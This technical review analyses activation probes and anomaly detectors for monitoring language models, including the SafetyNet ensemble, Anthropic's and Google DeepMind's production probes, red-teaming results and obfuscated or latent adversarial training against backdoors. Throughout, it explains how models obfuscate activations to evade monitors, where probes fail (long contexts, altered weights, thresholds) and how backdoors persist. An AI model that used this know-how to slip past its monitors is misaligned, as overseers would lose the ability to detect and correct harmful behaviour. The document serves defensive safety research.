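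CROW's MAD results look suspicious. For every model, CROW's accuracy and AUROC are the same to the decimal before and after obfuscation, and Llama-2 and Llama-3 have identical figures. Two different models would be very unlikely to produce the same results on thousands of examples.

### Why Sleeper Agents is harder

Chaudhary and Barez attribute the lower accuracy on Sleeper Agents to a smaller difference between harmful and normal internal states. The average reconstruction error was 0.179 higher for harmful cases than for normal ones on MAD, but only 0.009 higher on Sleeper Agents.

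Whether a gap is too small to be useful for detection depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose benign errors had a standard deviation of 0.09 on both datasets. The gap would then be about two standard deviations on MAD and a tenth of a standard deviation on Sleeper Agents. With k = 2, an autoencoder would catch about half the harmful MAD cases but only 3% of the harmful Sleeper Agents cases, barely above the 2.3% of harmless cases it would flag by mistake.

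The triggers may explain the difference. In MAD, the trigger adds a word that normal prompts lack, and this word can attract attention regardless of what the model does next. In Sleeper Agents, prompts with and without the trigger contain a year in the same phrase, and only the last digit differs. SafetyNet's high accuracy on MAD may therefore come partly from detecting an unusual word. Researchers could test this by inserting a different rare word into harmless prompts and counting the alarms.

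### How often four detectors raise a false alarm

If benign scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that one detector flags a harmless prompt is 1 − Φ(k). This is about 2.3% for k = 2 and 31% for k = 0.5. A harmless prompt passes the ensemble only if it passes every detector, so with four independent detectors

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(k)⁴

At k = 2, this is 1 − 0.977⁴, or about 8.8%. At k = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.691⁴, or 77%.

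Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At k = 2, the ensemble would flag about 88,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Even if it caught 99 of the 100 harmful ones, a reviewer would go through almost 900 alarms for each real case. At k = 0.5, the ensemble would raise about 771,000 false alarms.

Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, especially when all four use the same attention pattern. An unusually worded but harmless prompt could raise several scores at once. The next table assumes that every pair of detectors has the same correlation and that the scores are jointly normal.

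| Correlation between detectors | False-positive rate, k = 2 | False alarms per million, k = 2 | False-positive rate, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 88,000 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 72,000 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 43,000 | 43% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 23,000 | 31% |

Correlation between the four detectors reduces false alarms, but it also reduces the benefit of combining them. If each detector catches 70% of harmful cases, together they catch about 99% (1 − 0.3⁴) when their misses are independent, but only 70% when they all miss the same cases.

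Chaudhary and Barez measured much higher false-alarm rates than those calculated here for k = 2. Besides the 21% for Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3's activations, they report 25.5% on the activations of a Llama-2 model with a different backdoor. A skewed distribution of scores cannot explain either rate, because by Cantelli's inequality at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of scores, or 20% for k = 2, can lie more than k standard deviations above its mean. Either these tests used a lower threshold, or the harmless test cases differed from the benign data used to set it.

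The ensemble's rate can be estimated from a separate comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on MAD, which gives its AUROC as 0.66 to 0.78. If that AUROC was also computed from alarms, rearranging the earlier formula gives

false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × AUROC

For Llama-3's attention patterns before obfuscation, recall was 1.00 and AUROC 0.71, so the ensemble flagged about 58% of harmless cases. The same formula gives individual false alarm rates of roughly 25%, 31%, 11% and 42% for the four detectors. The ensemble's 58% falls between the 73% expected if the detectors' errors were independent and the 42% expected if they overlapped completely, so the errors seem to have been partly correlated. Across all the conditions in that comparison, the ensemble's estimated false alarm rate ranges from 32% to 68%. At 58%, the service with a million exchanges would get about 580,000 false alarms.

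### What accuracy counts

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the ensemble in some results, but its main results give 100% for every model on both datasets. The figures may differ because the 100% describes the Mahalanobis detector's raw scores rather than the ensemble's alarms. The ensemble's vote has no graded score, and Chaudhary and Barez attribute the separation on Sleeper Agents to the Mahalanobis detector.

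The meaning of "accuracy" is harder to settle. The first version of *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) reported 96% accuracy "in detecting harmful cases", which sounds like recall. Beatrix's results on Llama-2 support this reading, since its accuracy was 0.2% but its AUROC was 55.4%. If accuracy also counted harmless cases, 0.2% would mean that almost every verdict was wrong, and the AUROC would have been close to zero.

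But interpreting accuracy as recall does not work for SafetyNet on the obfuscated Llama-3. If 69.1% is recall, all four detectors missed the other 30.9% of harmful cases, so those cases scored below the threshold for Mahalanobis distance. For that detector to have an AUROC of 100%, every harmless case would have to score even lower, so none could be above the threshold. If the scores were normally distributed, 2.3% of harmless cases would be above it, and the AUROC could be at most 1 − 0.309 × 0.023 = 0.993. The paper also reports 100% accuracy for PCA alone on this model after obfuscation. If that is recall too, the ensemble's recall must also be 100%, because an alarm from any detector counts.

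If accuracy instead counts all correct verdicts, an ensemble that caught every harmful case could score 69.1% because of false alarms alone. It would be flagging at least 31% of harmless cases, or 62% if the test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. With equal numbers, the Sleeper Agents average would imply a false-positive rate of about 36%, not far from the 31% expected of a single detector at k = 0.5. But Llama-3's 100.0% before obfuscation would then require almost no false alarms, which is implausible at k = 2.

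Neither definition fits the whole table. The difference is large for an operator, because a monitor that scores 69.1% could either miss nearly a third of harmful cases or catch them all and block a large share of ordinary traffic.

### How the threshold was chosen

The paper's figures for Sleeper Agents are also inconsistent. SafetyNet's accuracy is 82.1% in the main results, below 38% in the limitations section, and 0% to 24% in an appendix. Beatrix scores under 6% on this dataset in the text, but between 59% and 66% in the table. The lower figures are probably left over from tests with a stricter threshold.

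If so, lowering the threshold accounts for most of the improvement, and a lower threshold raises recall even for a detector that cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Four independent detectors of this kind would catch 8.8% of harmful cases at k = 2 and 77% at k = 0.5. SafetyNet's reported figures of 0% to 24% and 82.1% are not much better. Beatrix is a clear example of the problem, since its accuracy on Sleeper Agents averaged 62% while its AUROC was about 51%, close to guessing. SafetyNet's AUROC of 100% suggests that it did much better than guessing, but that figure conflicts with its 82.1% accuracy if accuracy means recall.

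Chaudhary and Barez justify k = 0.5 by the dataset's "tighter representational distributions". Tightness alone does not justify a lower k, because a tighter benign distribution has a smaller standard deviation, which already brings the threshold μ + kσ closer to the mean. A lower k helps only if harmful cases lie fewer standard deviations from the benign mean, and checking this requires labelled harmful cases. The operator of an anomaly detector usually has none, so they would not know whether to set k to 2 or 0.5. Chaudhary and Barez could have made the comparison fair by reporting results for both datasets at the same k or the same measured false-positive rate.

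In one place, the paper instead writes the rule as μ ± kσ, which would also flag unusually low scores. With four independent detectors, this two-sided rule would give false-positive rates of 17% at k = 2 and 98% at k = 0.5.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by calibrating the ensemble as a whole. For each harmless validation example, convert the four scores to standard deviations from their benign means and keep the largest:

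m = max over j of (sⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of m gives a false-positive rate of about 1% on similar traffic, regardless of how the detectors are correlated or how their scores are distributed. For four independent, normally distributed scores, the threshold is k = 2.8. Because m is a graded score, the ensemble would also have a proper AUROC.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues use a related approach to monitor a model's outputs. A separate model scores the output as it appears, and they set the alarm threshold with risk control, a family of methods that use calibration data to keep a chosen error rate below a limit. On mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, this simple design was competitive with more advanced monitors based on sequential hypothesis tests. Such calibration depends on new traffic resembling the calibration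 data, so a developer would need to repeat it when the model or its users change.

### Whether anything defeats all four

Chaudhary and Barez write that no condition on MAD made all four detectors fail together. They think a signal hidden from one detector has to reappear in another, so a model could evade all four only by removing the harmful information, which would also weaken the harmful behaviour.

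The argument needs a proof that any internal state passing all four detectors must produce less harmful output. The introduction promises a formal bound on evasion, but the paper never gives one. The detectors' formulas do not supply one either. Passing Mahalanobis distance actually makes it easier to pass PCA. If λ₁ is the largest benign variance and D is the Mahalanobis distance, then

PCA distance ≤ √λ₁ × D

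because PCA distance adds up squared distances along some of the components, and each of these is at most λ₁ times its contribution to D². A pattern close to the benign mean by the Mahalanobis measure is therefore close by the PCA measure too, and a pattern exactly at the mean scores zero on both. At k = 2, the region that all four detectors accept contains at least 91% of benign patterns if their scores are independent and normal. A harmful case that looked like any of these would pass, and whether a model can produce one while still misbehaving is a question for experiments.

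The experiments did not test this directly, because none of the obfuscation training tried to lower all four scores at once. A stronger test is feasible, since earlier researchers trained models against several types of detector together, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Bailey and colleagues also found that obfuscation against an anomaly detector carried over to probes, which suggests that detectors can fail together.

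High false-positive rates further weaken the claim. An ensemble that flags 58% of harmless cases would flag many harmful ones even if it could not tell the two apart. In the hardest condition of the two-model comparison, Llama-2's attention patterns after obfuscation, the ensemble caught 78% of harmful cases and flagged an estimated 32% of harmless ones. This is better than chance, but far from the near-perfect headline figures. A convincing test would hold the ensemble's false-positive rate at 1%, train the model against all four scores, and check that the harmful behaviour remained after training.

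A detector that measures something other than the position of an activation would probably add more than a fifth detector of the same kind. *Functional Attribution* describes one, which works as follows. The defender starts with a small set of trusted examples and makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, the defender measures how well it still predicts the original model's output on the new input, and how well it predicts the trusted examples. If the same parts of the model produce both, these measurements should rise and fall together. A backdoor that depends on other parts of the weights should show a weaker correlation:

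score = average over trusted examples i of corr(loss on i, loss on the new input)

A low score counts as anomalous. The theory behind the method is that a hidden behaviour must use weights that can change without affecting normal performance, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it.

On language-model backdoors, this detector's AUROC was at least 0.98, including on models whose obfuscation had defeated detectors that read activations. It does not read activations, so its errors should be less correlated with SafetyNet's. But evaluating each input on many copies of the weights takes far more compute than reading one layer during a normal run, so the detector may be practical only for audits or for inputs already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute.

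## Probes in deployed systems: pooling, layers and second-stage classifiers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes for live traffic, and neither relies on SafetyNet's rule of flagging an input when any detector fires. A lightweight probe runs on every conversation, and a more compute-intensive classifier checks the few it flags, so a false alarm from the probe usually leads to some extra computation instead of a blocked user. How well this works depends on how the probe combines its token scores, which layers it uses, and whether it evaluates the response together with the prompt.

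### Turning many token scores into one

A linear probe can score every token, but an alarm needs a single score for the whole text. Combining the token scores into one is called pooling. The simplest method is to average them, as in the payroll example. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring each token before averaging also lets a developer show which tokens raised the score.

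Averaging token scores works badly when the harmful part of a text is short. In an invented example, two prompts have 1,000 tokens each, ordinary tokens score −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. One prompt contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that score 4 each. The other is harmless but contains one stray token that scores 4.

| Pooling method | Harmful passage of ten tokens | One stray token |
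|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Last token only | −2 | −2 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Highest moving average | 3.99 | 1 |
| Highest mean of any ten tokens in a row | 4 | −1.4 |

The mean and the last token miss the harmful passage, although in a real model attention might carry some evidence of it to the last token. The maximum catches it but also flags the harmless prompt. The moving average in the table gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average, so one stray token can still push it above the threshold. Only the ten-token window classifies both prompts correctly.

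In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared some of these methods on prompts about biological weapons. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. A probe that took the highest moving average instead did better than a classifier needing 2% but worse than one needing 9%. Another probe did about as well when they added a question about harmfulness to the end of the prompt and read the last token, but the main model then had to process the extra text.

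Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. The probe has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ exp(q · hₜ)(v · hₜ) / Σ exp(q · hₜ)

where hₜ is the activation of token t, or a transformed version of it. The exponentials are the weights, and v · hₜ is the token's score. This handles short passages better than the mean, but a long enough text still drowns them out. Suppose q · h is 8 higher for one harmful token than for every other token, which makes its weight about 2,981 times as large. It then has 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

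Taking the maximum score has the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

### How long contexts broke Gemini's probes

Both problems appeared when Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, then tested them on long prompts built from whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

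| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
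| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack, and the ordinary attention probe missed 88%. Using the highest-scoring ten-token window reduced the miss rate to 3%, with 1.2% false alarms. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

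AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and improve its score. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones took the maximum over tokens, similar to one that Kramár and colleagues had designed themselves. The search evaluated candidates partly on long prompts, so its result on long prompts only partly tests generalisation from short ones.

Better pooling helped much less against multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful intent emerges over several messages. The training set had only 41 of these, which may explain why the window probe missed 26% of them. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to evade detection. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

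The probes' overall error score may understate how far they trail Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score is a weighted average, and the paper's stated weights are 5 for each missed-attack rate and 50 for false alarms on unrelated traffic. But the published scores, 2.64% for the window probe and 2.04% for Flash, match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5 and the same error rates, they would be about 4.2% and 3.1%.

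The best design also depends on the traffic. On public datasets where test examples resembled training examples, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any alternative. A developer who expects only short prompts has little reason to use a window.

### Reading every layer and the whole exchange

While the Gemini probes read one layer, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* computes a linear score from the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector ψₜ for each token:

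zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

About 1.4% of jailbreaks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more got past it when it read fewer. The axial probe in *Telling FIBS* also reads several layers, but it combines them using attention.

In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 entries, reading every layer instead of one raises the number of independent directions in which activations can change without affecting a linear probe's score from 4,095 to 188,415. Reading more layers probably helps because the evidence is clearer at some depths than at others. An input also cannot change each layer's activation independently, because the layers share a residual stream. The layer comparison used a fixed collection of jailbreaks that people had written against other classifiers, so it does not measure how much harder all-layer probes are to evade on purpose.

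Reading the extra layers takes little compute. For a model of this size, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. Storing every layer's activations for training takes a lot of space, and Anthropic's researchers found it faster to recompute them during training. Kramár and colleagues, who use one layer, recommend saving activations to disk.

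The probe also reads the response in the context of the prompt, because a response can look harmless until one sees what the user asked. Anthropic tested this with standalone language-model classifiers before building the probe. Its older system judged prompts and responses separately, and people paid to attack it found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A single classifier that read both together had two in 226,000 queries, about half the rate, but needed 50% more computation. These counts are too small to be sure of the improvement. If both systems had the same underlying rate and discoveries were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be in the new system.

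*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also proposed probing the response as the model writes it, but in November 2026 Mitra said that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported.

### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

A probe that reads a response during generation has to judge it before it is complete. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore averages its scores over the last M tokens:

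z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The researchers used M = 16. The invented example below uses M = 4, so the first average is available at token 4.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer, score | −3 | −3 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Harmless answer, average | | | | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Harmful answer, score | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
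| Harmful answer, average | | | | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0, a probe without averaging would block the harmless answer at token 3. With averaging, that answer's score never rises above −1, so the probe lets it through. Averaging also delays the alarm on the harmful answer by two tokens, to token 7. A larger window suppresses more stray scores but delays real alarms further.

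Averaging does not help with training labels that cover a whole exchange. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer. The researchers therefore weight each token's loss by

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum covers all positions s that have an average. They set τ to 1. In the harmful answer above, tokens 4 to 8 get weights of 0.002, 0.006, 0.025, 0.143 and 0.824. The loss at each token is the usual cross-entropy, ln(1 + exp(−z̄ₜ)) for a harmful answer and ln(1 + exp(z̄ₜ)) for a harmless one.

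With this weighting, the loss on the harmful answer is 0.12, because the confident and correct score at token 8 dominates. With equal weights, it would be 1.29, mostly from the opening tokens. If the same scores came from a harmless answer, the loss would be 2.74 with this weighting and 1.04 with equal weights. The weighting strongly penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, which suits a system where one alarm stops the response.

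The researchers tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Each change helped on its own, and combining them helped most. Performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens and fell with much smaller or larger windows. The weighted loss also did better than training on the highest score so far, a method that learns from only one token at a time.

In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window used in training, so the probe needs to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores. The average gives the newest token the most weight, so it responds somewhat differently to a stray score than the window does.

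### Combining the probe with a second classifier

The finished probe missed fewer jailbreaks than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and nearly matched a classifier made from Haiku 4.5. But with every threshold set at the usual 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two separate classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the probe's and the Haiku classifier's errors being more independent. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which usually exaggerates the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

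The production system works in two stages. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and the system sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier only if the probe's score passes a threshold. It then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −4, the final score is −0.15. With a threshold of 0, the probe's score alone would have raised an alarm under SafetyNet's rule, but here a strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh it.

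Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that its first classifiers had refused. But in the research paper's comparison, the single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic and a cascade without probes refused 0.036%, both slightly less than the new system, which improves more clearly on compute.

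The new system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. An intermediate system, with a small language model as its first stage, had already reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and more efficient software. The probe accounts for most of the remaining factor of eight. The small model used 77% of the intermediate system's computation, so replacing it with a probe that needs almost none leaves 23%. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10% reduces that to roughly 13%, or one-eighth. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

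Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model decides the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts that went to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

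In either design, the second classifier never receives a harmful case that the probe scores as clearly harmless, so it cannot correct the error. In the earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues found that their cascades sometimes outperformed the compute-intensive classifier alone on fixed test data, but they warned that this improvement might disappear if attackers found the first stage easier to evade.

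### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming tested

Anthropic then paid people to attack the production system through its API. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

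That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. But the rate is based on one discovery, so its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, above the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The protected model, half the questions and the payments also changed between tests, which makes the comparison uneven. Attackers in such a programme may not be the strongest available. Experts outside it found attacks that worked across questions against the earlier cascade, which had no probes, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

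The result is still good evidence that skilled attackers who control only the text struggle to get past a probe and a classifier together. Anthropic goes further and says internal probes are harder to fool than a model's output, because internal representations are harder to manipulate. The red-teaming did not test this claim separately, since the attackers faced both detectors at once. Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest caution about relying on probes alone.

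The test did not cover models with altered weights, since all the attempts targeted a model that Anthropic had trained and still controlled. A backdoor or further training could change the activations that the probe uses, and Duan found that even routine updates can weaken a probe. The second classifier checks the text of an exchange only if the probe flags it, so it would never receive an exchange that the altered model had made look harmless to the probe. The test also provides little evidence about deception or sabotage by the model itself, where the text may contain nothing forbidden.

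### Thresholds on real traffic

A threshold that gives a probe few false alarms on curated prompts may give more on prompts from real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on four open-weight models. They trained a linear probe on 1,600 prompts and set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, the probe's false-alarm rate was between 12% and 20%.

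Setting the thresholds on real traffic corrected most of this but lowered the detection rate. On Llama-2, the linear probe's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no internal detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average, even though AUROCs reached 0.96. None of the attacks targeted the detectors, so Tehabsim and colleagues measured ordinary misses rather than misses caused by obfuscation.

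The averages hid large differences between kinds of jailbreak. One detector caught 11% of one kind at a 5.4% false-alarm rate and all of it at 7.6%, because the scores for these prompts lay just below the first threshold. Adding similar examples to the detector's reference data can raise detection of that kind, but it may lower detection of others. On Llama-3, doing so raised detection of that kind from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven from 79% to 73%. A developer therefore has to recheck detection of each kind of attack after every such addition.

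### Running a probe inside a serving system

Software that serves a language model processes many users' requests together, and a probe has to match each activation to the right user and token. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for doing this. A probe can run inline, with generation paused until it returns a result, or asynchronously, on copies of the activations while generation continues.

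Only an inline probe can stop a response before the next token, and whether it does depends on the software. With vLLM, a common serving program, at least one more token usually appears after the probe raises an alarm. The developer must also decide whether the system should continue or stop the response if the probe crashes or is too slow. Continuing leaves the response unmonitored, while stopping blocks harmless users. An asynchronous probe avoids the delay, but it may miss part of the response because, by default, the library discards the oldest queued activations when the probe falls behind.

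Simple software errors can make a monitor useless. For some models, vLLM returns a layer's MLP output separately from the residual stream, and code that takes only the first value will pass the probe the wrong vector. Anthropic's researchers found during red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was. A developer can test for such errors by running the same text through the training and serving software and comparing the probe's scores.

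### Whether rounding changes a probe's verdict

Even correct software does not reproduce activations exactly. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the system processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether these differences affect probes by training 768 of them on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then varying the batch size and numerical precision.

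For probes that read the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and about one verdict in 1,300 changed. At 32-bit precision, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

Probes that read generated text were less consistent, mainly because the text changed. A small rounding difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 25% of cases. Across all the changes tested, 2.8% of the probes' verdicts at that position changed. The rate was 12.9% when the generated text differed and 0.15% when it matched at every position checked.

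Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy, because about as many verdicts moved towards an alarm as away from one. At token 20, accuracy shifted by only 0.31 points on average. An operator who needs reproducible alarms would have to compare verdicts case by case. Khatri recommends either using software that gives the same result at any batch size or rerunning the finished text through the model in a fixed way before probing it.

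These figures may be lower than they would be for a safety monitor. The probes classified film reviews and spam, easy tasks with few borderline cases, in batches of at most 16 requests. One combination failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations became too large for a different 16-bit format to represent, and most of the stored values were not valid numbers. A monitor should treat such values as an error, since comparing them with a threshold would normally raise no alarm.

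## Training the model so that its monitor keeps working

Anthropic and Google DeepMind improved their probes and left the models unchanged. A developer who controls training can instead freeze the monitor and train the model so that harmful behaviour keeps triggering it.

Bailey and colleagues first tried repeatedly retraining a monitor on the cases it missed. Each new version caught all the earlier cases, but new ones still got past it after more than 70 rounds. A model seems able to represent harmfulness in too many ways for a monitor to learn them one at a time, although a much longer run might have succeeded. They then trained the model itself, using a method called obfuscated adversarial training (OAT), which is meant to reduce the number of ways the model can represent harmfulness.

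### The training loop

Bailey and colleagues tested OAT on Llama-3 8B with a linear probe for harmfulness. From the defender's side, it works as follows:

1. Train the probe to separate harmful from harmless activations, then freeze it.
2. Search for internal states in which the model still misbehaves but the probe's score is low.
3. Update the model, through a LoRA adapter, so that the frozen probe gives these cases a high score and ordinary harmless cases a low one.
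4. Repeat the search on the updated model, because the states that the probe misses change along with the model.

The update in step 3 minimises

loss = probe's error on missed harmful cases and on harmless cases + λ × KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model, and λ sets how much it counts.

For example, suppose the probe's score is the first entry of a two-entry activation. A missed harmful case at (−1, 3) scores −1, and its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e) = 1.31. If training moves it to (1.5, 3), the loss falls to 0.20. The second entry can stay the same, so the model can keep whatever information it stores there. Training needs harmless cases too, because the model could otherwise lower its loss by raising every score. Moving a harmless case from −2 to 1.5 would increase its loss from 0.13 to 1.70.

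The formula for this loss also predicts what the model will learn. For a harmful case with score z, training pushes the activation by an amount proportional to

w / (1 + exp(z))

where w is the probe's direction. The push is always along w, so the adapter should learn to write a signal in that direction. It also weakens as the score rises, from 0.73 times w at a score of −1 to 0.18 times w at 1.5. Once the probe classifies a case correctly, the model has little incentive to make the signal stronger, unless the search finds a new case that the probe misses.

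OAT made the monitor harder to evade but not robust. An attacker with full access to the model's internals needed about ten hours on one GPU to evade it instead of ten minutes, and the model then misbehaved in 35% of cases instead of 95%. Bailey and colleagues expect that more effort by the attacker would raise the 35%.

### How latent adversarial training differs

OAT grew out of latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. If h is an activation and δ a disturbance no longer than ε, LAT looks for the weights that minimise

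the average over examples of: max over δ of loss(output from h + δ, desired answer)

This version is untargeted because the disturbance may cause any kind of error. In targeted LAT, the developer looks for disturbances that produce a particular unwanted behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request.

LAT tries to prevent the unwanted behaviour itself, while OAT tries to prevent the monitor's low score.

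| | OAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| The defender searches for | Harmful cases with a low monitor score | Disturbances that make the model misbehave |
| Training corrects | The monitor's score | The model's output |
| Success means | High recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Good behaviour despite the disturbance |
| Requires a monitor | Yes | No |

The two methods also act on different parts of the model. A probe's score depends only on the layers before it, so OAT's probe loss changes which activations an input can produce. LAT can also change how the later layers respond to a disturbed activation. Suppose a model misbehaves when its tendency to misbehave rises by 2, and each unit of disturbance can raise that tendency by up to 0.8. A disturbance of length 3 can then raise it by 2.4, enough to make the model misbehave. If LAT reduces the 0.8 to 0.5, the same disturbance raises it by at most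 1.5, so the model still behaves well.

### What LAT achieved

The two main papers on LAT came out as preprints before appearing in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They implanted backdoors in models, trained them further on clean data, and compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input instead of the model's internal activations.

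LAT had a clear advantage on images. When each method was scored on its trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness, LAT's improvement was 68% greater for both unfamiliar attacks and backdoors triggered by a small patch. It was only 1.5% greater for backdoors triggered by natural features of an image, and LAT's advantage in text classification was about 1%.

The results for text generation were inconsistent. Casper and colleagues implanted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2 7B in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment but worse in the other. Both methods made a backdoor stronger in some runs, as did training with random disturbances. The results also depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed. They chose it partly by measuring how robust the resulting models were, which would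 be hard for a developer who does not know what is wrong with a model.

Targeted LAT produced larger gains for language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3 8B with plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate across these six tests was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after training that included LAT. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The LAT version was also trained on disturbed token vectors, so LAT may not account for the whole gain. On Llama-2, the same combination matched or beat a strong adversarial training method on all but one measure, with less than 1/700 as many passes through the model.

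The backdoor results are probably the most useful to a company that has downloaded a model it does not trust. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless answers, using a general collection of harmful text and without knowing the triggers. Ordinary preference training did little, and it strengthened one of the backdoors. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) worked much better on all five. In one model, the average safety score when the trigger was present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary training and to 2.7 with LAT. The defender still had to know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like.

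LAT also made the removal of hazardous knowledge somewhat harder to reverse. A small amount of retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model when LAT had been used, compared with 74.7% when it had not. All these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues found LAT difficult to tune.

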